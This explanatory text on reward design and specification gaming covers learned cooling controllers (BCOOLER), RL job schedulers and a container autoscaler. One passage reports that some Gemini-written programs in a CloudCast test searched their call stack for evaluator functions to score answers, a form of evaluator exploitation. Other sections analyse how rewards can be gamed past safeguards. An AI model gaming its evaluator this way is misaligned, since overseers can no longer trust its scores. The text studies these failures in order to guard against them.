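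The ten networks had the same design and learned from the same data. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. Let $\mu$ be the average of their ten predictions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. BCOOLER kept a candidate $a$ only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

for every reading $c$ with an upper limit $u$, and applied the mirror image of this test to lower limits. From the candidates that remained, it chose the one with the smallest value of

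$$\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a),$$

where $E$ is the plant's energy use. Disagreement therefore counted against a candidate twice, as a safety margin on the limits and as a penalty on the energy forecast. The team gave the penalty a weight of 1.

In about 5% of intervals, or roughly 14 times in a full day of control, BCOOLER picked at random from the remaining candidates, favoring those with low predicted energy use and high disagreement among the networks. These experiments provided data on settings that the networks predicted poorly. The team retrained the networks every day.

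The team used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers running and left the other settings to the networks. Each chiller could start and stop at most once every two hours, and a 15-minute forecast can't show whether the remaining chillers will meet demand for that long after one shuts down.

### Why the best of 100,000 forecasts looks too good

Suppose that all 100,000 candidates would really use 500 kW, and that the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 kW. The forecasts are right on average, but the controller takes the lowest one, which is the lowest only because of its error. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give a close approximation for the expected size of the largest of $n$ such errors, in standard deviations:

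$$\Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{e^{-\gamma}}{n}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. For $n$ = 100,000 the result is about 4.4, so the chosen candidate would appear to save 22 kW more than it does. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even with very few options. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which the best-looking of three equally good options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

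BCOOLER's overestimate was probably smaller than 4.4 standard deviations. Candidates with nearly the same settings have nearly the same errors, so 100,000 candidates have far fewer than 100,000 independent errors. With 50 independent errors, the overestimate would be 2.25 standard deviations. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) shows that real differences between the options also reduce it. If half the variation in the forecasts is real, the overestimate shrinks by about 30%.

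An inflated forecast does no harm by itself. If every forecast is equally noisy, the lowest one is still the best guess. The trouble starts when some forecasts are noisier than others, because the noisiest have the best chance of looking exceptionally good. In this invented example, every candidate would again use 500 kW, but the old rules rarely tried 100 of them, and the networks predict those badly:

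| | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 99,900 | 100 |
| Typical error of one network | 5 kW | 20 kW |
| Typical error of the average of ten | 1.6 kW | 6.3 kW |
| Apparent saving of the luckiest candidate | 7 kW | 16 kW |
| The same after subtracting the disagreement | 2 kW | −4 kW |

Without a penalty, BCOOLER would choose an unfamiliar setting more than half the time, even if those settings really used 8 kW more than the familiar ones. The penalty counts 20 kW against the unfamiliar settings but only 5 kW against the familiar ones, so BCOOLER would usually choose a familiar setting instead.

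*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (Mahdian, Mao and Wang, 2022) supports giving each option a separate handicap for uncertainty, but not BCOOLER's weight of 1. It proves that picking the option with the highest noisy value can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even with two options and errors that average zero. It also proves that subtracting a suitable offset from each option's value, based only on how that option's error is distributed, always comes within a constant factor of the best rule. But the constant in the proof is 57,000, and the offset isn't the standard deviation. When the errors are symmetric, picking the highest value also comes within a constant factor.

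The larger weakness is that disagreement reveals only the errors that the networks don't share. Let $\sigma_1$ be the typical error of one network, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of $k$ such errors as $\sigma_1^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)/k\right]$. For ten networks this works out as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Visible disagreement | Actual error of the average |
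|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 $\sigma_1$ | 0.32 $\sigma_1$ |
| 0.5 | 0.71 $\sigma_1$ | 0.74 $\sigma_1$ |
| 0.9 | 0.32 $\sigma_1$ | 0.95 $\sigma_1$ |

As the networks' errors become more correlated, the forecast gets worse and the penalty gets smaller. BCOOLER's networks had the same design and data, so their errors were probably strongly correlated, but the team doesn't report the correlation.

Choosing a setting because its forecast is too optimistic is called model exploitation, and it can also happen with simulators learned from power-plant data. Daily retraining gave BCOOLER some protection, because the actual energy use of any overrated setting it tried went into the next day's training data. The team calculated the reported savings from measured energy use, not from the forecasts.

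### How the trials measured savings

A plant uses more energy on a hot or busy day, whichever controller runs it. The team therefore alternated BCOOLER and the old rules daily, so that both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. They discarded the first two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by how much time fell in it.

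BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the original paper introduces them. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, probably because a controller has few choices when a plant is near full capacity. The team had tuned the old rules before the trials, so savings over a typical plant might be larger. In one trial the savings grew over time. The team suggests this could be due to more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather, but the trial can't separate their effects.

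The BCOOLER test was better than most. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on live tests of heating and cooling controllers and concluded that 71% used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. Its criteria for a reliable test were a measured rather than simulated baseline, control of all or a large part of a building, and a duration of at least a week. Commercial tests that met these criteria saved 15% of energy on average, so BCOOLER's savings are unremarkable in size, which makes them easier to believe.

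The daily alternation may still have slightly overstated BCOOLER's savings. Walls and floors store heat, and Khabbazi and colleagues warn that the effects can last for several days. If rooms ran a little warm under BCOOLER, the old rules would have had to remove the stored heat the next day, lowering BCOOLER's energy use and raising theirs. Discarding two hours wouldn't remove all of this effect. Indoor temperature records would show whether the rooms ran warmer under BCOOLER. The BCOOLER team also gives no margin of error for either saving. This is common in the field, where only 9% of the reviewed papers gave a confidence interval.

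Matching hours by building load also removes much of the false saving that a controller can get by delivering less cooling than the building needs. Undercooling lowers the measured load, so those hours are compared with hours when the old rules also delivered little cooling. Cooling more than necessary would be harder to detect in this comparison. BCOOLER's reward did not encourage it, though, because the reward was based on total energy use, not energy per ton of cooling.

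### Energy inside and outside the reward

BCOOLER often set the cooling towers to produce colder water than the old rules did. The towers used more power, the chillers used less, and the plant's total power fell. This was a legitimate improvement. The reward counted the towers and the chillers together, so moving work from one to the other could raise the reward only if total power fell.

The reward counted only the plant's energy use, not that of the fans inside the buildings. At times BCOOLER made the supply water as warm as its limit allowed, which saves chiller energy but can make the fans work harder, as the warm-water policy did in the invented example of a single chiller. Extra fan energy could therefore have offset some of the plant's saving. The temperature limit limited this effect, and nothing in the published results suggests that it was large, but the team doesn't report how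 much energy the fans used.

A simulation of a heated building gives an idea of how much such a boundary can matter. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) used a new controller to heat a quarter of the floor area for five cold days. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, but heat leaked into it from the rest of the building, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the real saving was only $0.62. The mechanism at the Trane sites would involve fans instead of leaking heat, but the remedy is also to meter the neighboring equipment.

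The evidence on comfort is indirect too. BCOOLER kept within the building managers' limits about as often as the old rules did, and the team infers from this that occupants stayed as comfortable as before. That is good evidence only if the limits reflected what made people comfortable.

### The chiller sensors that read 2°F high

Each chiller had a sensor that measured the temperature of the water leaving it, and the chiller adjusted itself until the reading matched the setpoint. A separate sensor measured the water temperature in the common supply pipe, and the managers had set an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C) on that reading.

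In some periods the chiller sensors read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, although the water temperature was nearly the same at both. A chiller set to 45°F then produced a supply reading of 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F instead, which brought the supply reading to 45°F and saved energy without breaking the limit. It needed no special knowledge of sensors because its networks predicted the supply reading for each chiller setting, and those predictions included the 2°F gap.

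The team describes this as a correction for badly calibrated sensors. Whether it was one depends on which sensor was wrong. Let $S$ be the chiller setpoint, $e_c$ the error of the chiller sensor and $e_s$ the error of the supply sensor, and ignore any real change in temperature between them. The chiller stops adjusting when its own sensor reads $S$, so

$$\text{real water temperature} = S - e_c, \qquad \text{supply reading} = S - e_c + e_s.$$

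The data show only the gap, $e_c - e_s$ = 2°F. Several combinations of errors fit it, and with a setpoint of 47°F they lead to different water temperatures:

| Faulty sensor | Supply reading | Real water temperature | Real water within 45°F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 45°F | 45°F | Yes |
| Each sensor is off by 1°F | 45°F | 46°F | No, 1°F too warm |
| Supply sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F | No, 2°F too warm |

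The last two rows describe possible events that nobody reported. The team's explanation is plausible because, in one example of drift they show, recalibrating the chiller sensors abruptly changed the relationship between the two readings, which suggests that the chiller sensors had been inaccurate. However, they don't describe checking the supply sensor against an independent thermometer.

If the supply sensor had been the faulty one, BCOOLER would have behaved the same way and received the same reward. This would have been specification gaming, because BCOOLER would have satisfied the written limit while defeating the limit's purpose. The safeguards would not have detected this because they used the same reading. The filter would have predicted 45°F, the monitor would have recorded 45°F, and retraining would have trained the ten networks to predict 45°F, so all of them could have agreed.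 Building occupants might have noticed slightly warmer or more humid air, but a 2°F error might also have been too small to notice.

An older rule that always set the chillers to 45°F would have been safer with a faulty supply sensor, because it didn't use that sensor to choose the setpoint. With a faulty chiller sensor, it would have wasted energy by making the water too cold. BCOOLER removed that waste but made the real temperature depend entirely on the supply sensor. If that sensor had drifted further down over the months, BCOOLER would have raised the chiller setpoints to match.

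In a plant with several chillers, comparing the sensors is an easy way to narrow down which one is faulty. If one chiller's sensor reads differently from the supply sensor and the others don't, the chiller's sensor is probably faulty. If all of them differ from the supply sensor by the same amount, the supply sensor is the first to check. An operator could also set an alarm for any growing gap between the two kinds of sensor, and have a technician measure the water before the controller is allowed to compensate.

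### Limits that left no allowed action

The team and the building managers wrote down 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. The managers could easily tell when a situation was wrong, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that a program could check. One temperature limit depended on six other numbers, some of them measurements and others values that a manager could change. Roughly, the formula moved the limit between two values as a third quantity changed, then added 3 degrees and applied a cap. Changing any of the six numbers could make this limit conflict with another.

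In some intervals during the trials, BCOOLER produced no action, and the engineers found that conflicting limits had caused the filters to remove every candidate. Suppose, for example, that a chiller's setpoint may change by at most 1°F at a time and may not exceed 48°F. If a manager lowers the maximum to 44°F while the chiller is set to 48°F, no next setting satisfies both limits.

Other limits were too tight without being contradictory. The engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, and several times they found that BCOOLER would have chosen the same action as the old rules if its limits had allowed it. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The engineers worked with Trane to relax the limits in these cases.

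These errors were relatively safe, since they only reduced energy savings or returned the plant to its old rules. A missing limit would be more dangerous and harder to find. Engineers can notice a limit that is too tight because an action is missing or savings are lost, but a missing limit produces no error message and may even improve the savings. A team that fixes only the problems it notices will therefore tend to loosen the specification over time. Comparing decisions with the old rules can also help engineers find missing limits, if they ask why the old rules never did something that the new controller does often.

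The team considered putting the limits into the reward as penalties. They found it very hard to get managers to say how large the penalty for a violation should be, and chose the filter partly for that reason. BCOOLER checked its own settings directly, so it could guarantee that they stayed within the limits. It could only predict the sensor readings, so the limits on those held only as far as the predictions were right.

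### The model that ignored its own settings

Early versions of the networks predicted the plant's behavior accurately but were nearly useless for controlling it, because they had learned to forecast energy use from the weather and load alone, regardless of the settings BCOOLER proposed.

The cause was the training data. The old rules were fixed, so many settings had barely changed in almost a year of records. Suppose a plant's power in kilowatts is

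$$P = 100 + 0.5L - 8(s - 44),$$

where $L$ is the load in tons and $s$ is the chiller setpoint in degrees Fahrenheit. If the old rules always used 44°F, the last term is zero throughout the records. A network that learns $P = 100 + 0.5L$ then makes no errors at all on that data. At a load of 800 tons it predicts 500 kW, which is right for 44°F. It also predicts 500 kW for 46°F, where the plant would really use 484 kW.

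Such a model makes the selection effect much worse. If the forecasts barely respond to the settings, the small remaining differences among the 100,000 candidates are mostly noise, so the controller chooses mostly by forecast error. The ten networks may not disagree enough to expose the problem, because they can all learn the same shortcut from the same records.

The engineers exposed the fault with what they called unit tests, after the software engineering term for small checks of single behaviors. In each test, they changed only one setting in a recorded situation and compared the change in the forecast with the change experts expected. In one, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42°F. In another, they changed the number of chillers. Two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons, and a good model should predict both.

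Cooling experts proposed a few dozen such relationships, and the engineers checked them against historical data. A program then generated many tests from the relationships. The engineers scaled each relationship so that none dominated, then averaged the gaps between the predicted and expected changes to get one score. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The engineers fixed most of the problem with two changes. They cut the networks' input measurements from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs, so the networks had to rely more on the settings. The networks still got some relationships wrong, including the effect of the pumps that serve the cooling towers. The engineers then tried training only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, because the settings varied more on those days, even though they had about ten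 times as much data from the old rules. The trials were too short to measure how much each change helped.

Ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse as the model did better on the unit tests, and the team accepted that. They needed a model that could predict what would happen if they changed something, and prediction error was only a proxy for that. The unit tests were a better proxy, but they covered only relationships experts already knew. A model that had correctly learned an unexpected relationship could also have done worse on them. And they wouldn't have revealed the faulty supply sensor, because the historical data came from the same instruments.

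### Who could switch BCOOLER off and on

The old rules ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant followed them only after an operator on Trane's side flipped a switch. The building-management system still ran its own safety checks and could change a recommendation before it reached the equipment.

Control went back to the old rules automatically when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or when a bug or conflicting limits kept it from producing an action. The Google and DeepMind team and Trane could also switch it off by hand if a recommendation worried them. Only Trane could turn it back on, again by hand, which gave the final decision to the company responsible for the building's controls. The engineers discovered some of the data problems only when they looked into why BCOOLER had lost control.

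Like most of Google's eight mechanisms, the automatic triggers responded to broken limits and technical failures. They would not have responded to extra fan energy in the buildings or to a supply sensor that read low. The alternating days were better suited to detecting the extra fan energy, provided that someone metered the fans, but they were part of the experiment and not a permanent safeguard. Running the old rules one day in ten would keep the comparison going and, at a site where BCOOLER saves 13%, would reduce the saving by only about 1.3 percentage points.

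## Job schedulers that keep the average low by making large jobs wait

A cooling controller can improve its score by shifting energy use to equipment that its reward leaves out, such as server fans. A job scheduler can similarly lower the average wait across all users by making a few users' jobs wait longer.

The scheduler works on a cluster, a group of machines that many people share. Users submit jobs, each of which needs some processors and memory for some time, and the scheduler decides which waiting job starts next. Operators often judge the result by job completion time, $C_j$, which runs from a job's arrival to its finish. Another common measure is slowdown, which divides the completion time by the time $T_j$ that the job needs to run:

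$$S_j = \frac{C_j}{T_j}.$$

A job that starts immediately has a slowdown of 1. A nine-hour wait gives a one-hour job a slowdown of 10, but a ten-hour job a slowdown of only 1.9. Dividing by running time keeps long jobs from dominating the average, but it also makes their waiting count for little.

### How DeepRM learned to hold back long jobs

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early reinforcement learning scheduler called DeepRM and tested it in simulation. DeepRM observes how much of each resource is in use over the next 20 time steps, what the first ten waiting jobs need, and how many more jobs are behind them. It then schedules one of those ten jobs or stops for now. Time doesn't advance while it keeps choosing jobs, so it can schedule several in one step. It can't interrupt a job that has started.

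The reward at each step is

$$r = -\sum_{j \in J} \frac{1}{T_j},$$

where $J$ contains every unfinished job, whether waiting or running. A job that spends $C_j$ steps in the system contributes $-C_j/T_j$ in total, which is the negative of its slowdown. With no discounting, the policy with the highest total reward therefore has the lowest mean slowdown. Each step of delay costs 1 for a one-step job but only 1/15 for a 15-step job.

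Four-fifths of the simulated jobs took 1 to 3 time steps and the rest took 10 to 15. Mao and colleagues compared DeepRM with hand-written rules, including shortest-job-first and Tetris*, which favors both short jobs and tight packing of the machines. These rules always start another job if one fits, but DeepRM can leave room unused. When jobs arrived 10% faster than the cluster could process them, there were 23.4% of time steps in which DeepRM held back a job that would have fit. More than 99% of the jobs it held back were long. Short jobs that arrived soon afterward could then start right away, so short jobs had a lower slowdown than under Tetris* and long jobs had a higher one. Mao and colleagues consider holding back long jobs the best strategy for a busy cluster with this mix of jobs.

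They also trained a second version of DeepRM to minimize mean completion time instead. At a load of 130%, the schedulers compared as follows:

| Scheduler | Mean slowdown | Mean completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest-job-first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

The version trained on slowdown had by far the lowest slowdown, but its jobs took longer on average than under either hand-written rule. For an operator who cared about completion time and used slowdown as a proxy, this would be the kind of reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. Mao and colleagues had set out to minimize slowdown, so for them the longer completion times were a trade-off.

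### How an average can hide a job that never runs

In this invented example, one machine runs one job at a time. A 10-hour job and a 1-hour job arrive at time 0, and another 1-hour job arrives every hour after that, for ten 1-hour jobs in total. The scheduler can run the long job first or last.

| | Long job first | Long job last |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the long job | 10/10 = 1 | 20/10 = 2 |
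| Slowdown of each short job | 11/1 = 11 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Mean slowdown | 111/11 ≈ 10.1 | 12/11 ≈ 1.1 |
| Mean completion time | 10.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Longest wait | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Holding back the long job is easy to defend here because it makes only one user wait ten hours, rather than ten users. In either order, the longest wait is ten hours and the machine finishes all the work at hour 20.

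If the short jobs never stop arriving, a scheduler that always prefers them never runs the long job, a problem known as starvation. If the operator averages only over finished jobs, the mean slowdown is 1, the lowest possible value. Running the long job would raise the mean, because every later short job would then finish ten hours late.

Counting unfinished jobs helps surprisingly little. After $n$ hours, $n$ short jobs have finished with a slowdown of 1, and the long job has a slowdown so far of $n/10$. The mean is

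$$\frac{n + n/10}{n + 1},$$

which approaches 1.1 as $n$ grows. After 1,000 hours the long job has waited for six weeks, and the mean is still about 1.1.

DeepRM's reward includes unfinished jobs, but it has the same weakness. Leaving the long job in the queue lowers the reward by 0.1 per hour. Running it would leave ten short jobs waiting at all times from then on, which would lower the reward by 10 per hour, so the policy with the higher reward never runs it. This couldn't happen in DeepRM's training, where only a fixed number of jobs arrived and each episode lasted until all of them had finished, but a real cluster may always have more jobs coming. Its operator could detect starvation with an alarm on the age of the oldest waiting job, which would keep rising in this example.

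### Is this specification gaming?

Shortest-job-first would produce the same schedule in the endless example, but few people would call it gaming. Its only rule is to run the shortest jobs first, so an operator who installs it knows that long jobs may wait. DeepRM learned a similar preference from a reward that has no term for long jobs as a group, and an operator who looked only at the average might not notice. DeepRM also went further than shortest-job-first by leaving machines partly idle while jobs waited.

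Whether the behavior is gaming depends on what the operator wanted from the cluster. Mao and colleagues wanted a low mean slowdown, achieved it, and reported that long jobs waited longer as a result, so DeepRM's behavior is better described as a legitimate surprise. The same policy would be specification gaming if the operator mainly wanted to run long jobs. To tell the difference, the operator would have to measure the waits of long jobs separately.

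### Reserving machines for large jobs

Decima (2019) is a learned scheduler for data-processing jobs. Each job consists of many tasks, some of which need the output of others. A neural network uses these dependencies to choose which tasks to run next and how many machines to use for them. In *DRAS*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that Decima doesn't reserve machines for large jobs. They argue that it doesn't need to, because a large data-processing job can make progress on a few machines at a time.

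Most supercomputer jobs can't be split up like this. They need all their machines at once, so a large job here is one that needs many machines, even if it doesn't run for long. Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, had 4,360 machines for ordinary users' jobs. If a job needs 4,000 of them and smaller jobs start whenever a few become free, 4,000 may never be free at the same time.

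The usual remedy is a reservation. When the next job in line doesn't fit, the scheduler sets a start time for it and stops other jobs from taking the machines it will need. The scheduler can still backfill, which means running smaller jobs on those machines if they will finish before the reserved time. Many supercomputers combine both methods with a first-come, first-served queue.

DRAS adds reservations and backfilling to a learned scheduler. A neural network picks a job from the front of the queue. If the job fits, it starts. If it doesn't, DRAS reserves machines for the earliest possible time, and the network then chooses jobs to fill the gaps. The network decides which job gets a reservation, but it can't later delay that job by starting others.

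Fan and colleagues replayed 21 months of job records from Theta and calculated how long jobs would have waited under each scheduler:

| Scheduler | Reserves machines? | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with backfilling | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS (four versions) | Yes | 14 to 20 days |
| Largest job that fits | No | 95 days |
| Modified Decima | No | 170 days |
| Random choice | No | 170 days |

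No real user waited 170 days, and the longest waits in Theta's own records were similar to those under DRAS. The likely cause of the 170-day wait is the lack of reservations. The wait isn't evidence that Decima gamed its reward, because random choice has no reward to game and did just as badly. Fan and colleagues had also removed the part of Decima that processes task dependencies, and they tested it on jobs it wasn't designed for.

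Changing the reward can reduce starvation too, but the replay suggests that it isn't enough. On Theta, DRAS's reward gave equal weight to choosing jobs that had waited a long time, choosing jobs that needed many machines, and keeping machines busy. Fan and colleagues gave the same objective to a conventional optimizer that couldn't make reservations, and the longest wait under it was twice as long as under DRAS.

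Even with reservations, lowering the average wait can lengthen the longest one. In September 2019, Theta's users submitted six jobs that each needed the whole machine for 24 hours, compared with the usual two a month. A scheduler had to delay either these jobs or everyone else's. In the replay, the best version of DRAS had a much lower average wait than first come, first served, but a slightly longer maximum wait.

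### A re-test and two newer schedulers

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, June 2026) reports a re-test of DeepRM and Decima as part of a wider study. Over 30 simulated runs, DeepRM's mean slowdown was 36.5, against 61.0 for Tetris*. The researchers made sure that the simulator wasn't silently dropping jobs as they arrived, which matters because a dropped job, like one that never finishes, can disappear from the average.

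In a re-test using its released evaluation, Decima's mean completion time was 3.0% lower than that of the strongest conventional scheduler included there, a rule that divides the machines among jobs in fixed shares. The original paper had reported a 21% improvement over carefully tuned rules on a 25-machine test cluster. The re-test doesn't refute that figure, because the released code contains only a simulator and outsiders can't repeat the cluster comparison. Decima also beat a stronger rule that Khilji and colleagues added, which favors the job with the least work left. All these results are averages, so they don't show how large jobs fared.

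RLTune, which Dongare, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads*, schedules machine learning jobs on clusters with several types of graphics processor. The learned policy only ranks the waiting jobs, up to 256 at a time, and a conventional solver decides how to place the top-ranked ones. For each training batch of 256 jobs, the reward is the difference between an existing scheduler's total score and RLTune's. If the score is waiting time, the reward is the total waiting time RLTune saves across the batch.

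RLTune gets its reward only after scheduling the whole batch, so it can't improve its score by leaving out a difficult job. It could still put a large job last if that saved the other jobs more waiting than it added for the large one. One of its inputs gives more weight to jobs that have waited a long time, but RLTune uses it mainly when the free processors are close together. When they are scattered across many machines, the inputs favor short jobs.

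Dongare and colleagues tested RLTune on records from three large clusters, then in a live trial on a five-machine cluster with 1,024 artificial jobs. The cluster ran Slurm, a widely used scheduler, and RLTune adjusted the jobs' priorities every minute. Compared with Slurm alone, the average wait fell by 30.5%, and the time to finish all the jobs fell from 9.8 days to 7.4. No job can have waited longer than those 7.4 days, which limits how bad starvation can have been, but this is weak evidence about a cluster where new jobs keep arriving. RLTune leaves urgent jobs and those with a promised level of service to the ordinary scheduler if they can't tolerate the delay RLTune adds.

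*Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner even less control. Schedulers such as Kubernetes first rule out machines that can't run a job, for example because they lack memory, then rank the rest with several scoring functions. The learner changes only the weights of those functions. In simulation, this improved performance by 33% on average over fixed weights and by 12% over the best competing tuning method. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning often finds unintended shortcuts in its training environment, so they gave the learner only a rough description of the cluster and its jobs. Poor weights could still place jobs badly, though never on a machine that fails the checks, and the checks don't limit how long a job waits.

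### Schedulers written by language models

Researchers have also used language models to write scheduling programs. The model proposes a program, an evaluator runs it on test workloads and scores it, and the model then tries to improve on the most promising programs. AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, works this way, and Google has applied it to scheduling in its data centers. The resulting schedulers are ordinary code that people can read. They don't learn from a reward while they run, so they aren't reinforcement learning controllers. But the search that produces the code optimizes a score, so it can exploit a faulty evaluator.

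*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, mostly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve. In one task, a program had to finish a computing job before a deadline as cheaply as possible. It could rent spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but that the cloud company can take back at any time. If the score depended only on cost, the program could do well by waiting indefinitely for a cheap machine, and the job might never finish.

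Cheng and colleagues rejected any program that missed a deadline. This rule protects each job individually, which an average can't do. In simulation, the best remaining program saved 7% more on average than the best published rule and met every deadline. It waited for reliable spot instances, but only when there was enough time left. In a version of the task with several cloud regions, the deadline rule also ruled out some programs produced between iterations 5 and 12, which cut costs aggressively but fell too far behind to finish on time.

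Other loopholes are harder to anticipate. Cheng and colleagues list ignoring constraints and exploiting the evaluator among the common failures of this kind of search. A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), recommends testing programs on diverse workloads and restricting which parts of the code the language model can edit. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions.

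*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) documents specification gaming in tests on CloudCast, a task in which a program has to find a cheap way to transfer data between clouds. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to use the evaluator instead of solving the problem from the information provided. One looked for names such as "sim" and "eval" in the chain of functions that had called it, then tried to use the matching functions to score several possible answers and return the best one. There is no sign that anyone deployed this program, which would have had no evaluator to call on a real network.

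The researchers found the exploit by reading the programs. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while cheating ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter would also discard a genuine solution that scored above the cutoff and keep a cheating one that scored below it. A more direct fix would be to run each program in a separate process that can't reach the evaluator's code.

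## Container autoscaling and a cost function that hid constant changes

An autoscaler automatically adjusts how much computing power a web service gets as its traffic rises and falls. The service runs indefinitely, unlike the jobs handled by a job scheduler, which share a fixed set of machines and eventually finish.

Many cloud services run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs so that many copies can run side by side. An autoscaler can scale a service horizontally, by adding or removing containers, or vertically, by changing how much processor time and memory each container gets. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers, has a separate component for each job. Its Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) follows a simple rule:

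$$\text{new number of containers} = \left\lceil \text{current number} \times \frac{\text{measured processor use}}{\text{target processor use}} \right\rceil.$$

If four containers are running at 90% of their capacity and the target is 60%, the HPA asks for six.

Changing the number or size of containers can disrupt the service. A new container takes a few seconds to several minutes to start. When *KOSMOS*, another autoscaling system, appeared in 2021, Kubernetes had to stop and restart a container to resize it. An autoscaler that makes frequent changes can therefore hurt users even if it provides the right amount of computing power on average.

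### Weights as exchange rates

*Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) presents controllers that scale in both directions, tested in simulation and on a prototype built on Docker Swarm, another container system. *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning* (Rossi, 2018) describes an earlier version. That version observes the number of containers, their processor use and the share of a processor that each one gets. In its simpler form, it can add or remove a container, raise or lower the share, or do nothing.

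The controller learns to minimize a cost, which is the same as maximizing a reward equal to the negative of that cost. Khilji and colleagues give the 2019 weights:

$$c = 0.90\,c_{\text{perf}} + 0.09\,c_{\text{res}} + 0.01\,c_{\text{rcf}}.$$

The first term of the cost function penalizes responses that take longer than promised, the second grows with the resources in use, and the third penalizes each reconfiguration, meaning any change to the containers.

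If each term ranges from 0 to 1, a time step with a violation costs as much as 90 reconfigurations. Reconfiguring is then worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a violation in the next step by more than 1/90, or about 1.1 percentage points. Saving resources can also justify frequent changes. For a service that can use up to ten containers, running one fewer saves 0.009 per step. Removing a container and later restoring it costs 0.02, so this lowers the total cost if the service can do without the container for at least three steps.

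Whether 0.01 is a reasonable weight for reconfiguration depends on how much harm a reconfiguration does. According to Rossi's 2018 slides, vertical scaling makes the application unavailable, which most users would consider worse than a slow response. Yet the 2019 weight for reconfiguration is only a ninetieth of the weight for slow responses. In the 2018 version the weights were 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, so the ratio was 980 to 1. The slides also list how often each controller reconfigured, which ranged from 34% to 93%. Anyone who looked at these figures could see the frequent changes, but the changes barely affected the total cost.

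### The 2026 re-test

Khilji and colleagues re-tested Rossi's controller in simulation, and also re-tested the job schedulers DeepRM and Decima. They first reproduced six published measurements to within 0.4%. Before running any test with a disturbance, they wrote down nine predictions, three per system, along with the comparison controller, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test for each. They predicted that the learned systems would do worse than conventional ones under three disturbances: late measurements, workloads with occasional very long tasks, and small errors added to what the learned system observes.

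They compared Rossi's controller with a threshold rule that came with the simulator and has no protection against rapid swings. They divided the simulator's standard workload into 30 separate windows and ran both controllers on each, so that neither could benefit from an easier window. In a second set of tests, they replaced the threshold rule with a controller that follows the HPA's specification.

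| Condition | Learned controller's lead over the threshold rule | Learned controller's lead over the HPA-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Measurements 10 seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| Occasional very long tasks | −106 | −52 |
| Errors in the learned controller's observations | −91 | −37 |

The figures are in units of the cost function, and a negative lead means the conventional controller had the lower cost. Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were about Rossi's controller, but it had already lost to the threshold rule in all 30 windows under normal conditions. The disturbances widened the gap.

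The failed predictions are weak evidence that learned controllers are robust, because several conventional controllers in the tests were also flawed. The results also depended on the test procedure. Rossi's controller normally keeps learning while it runs, and when the researchers turned this learning off, its 965-unit lead under delay became a 234-unit deficit. They conclude that existing comparisons can't show whether learning improves the management of cloud services.

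The total cost also hid a large difference in behavior. Under normal conditions, the learned controller made about 1,500 reconfigurations per window and the threshold rule made 56. The extra 1,444 changes add only about 14 units to the learned controller's cost at a penalty of 0.01 per change, but would add about 433 at 0.30. When Khilji and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 units to 487. Their main results give the original lead as 86, and they don't explain the difference. None of the penalties they tried changed which controller had the lower total cost in any of the four conditions.

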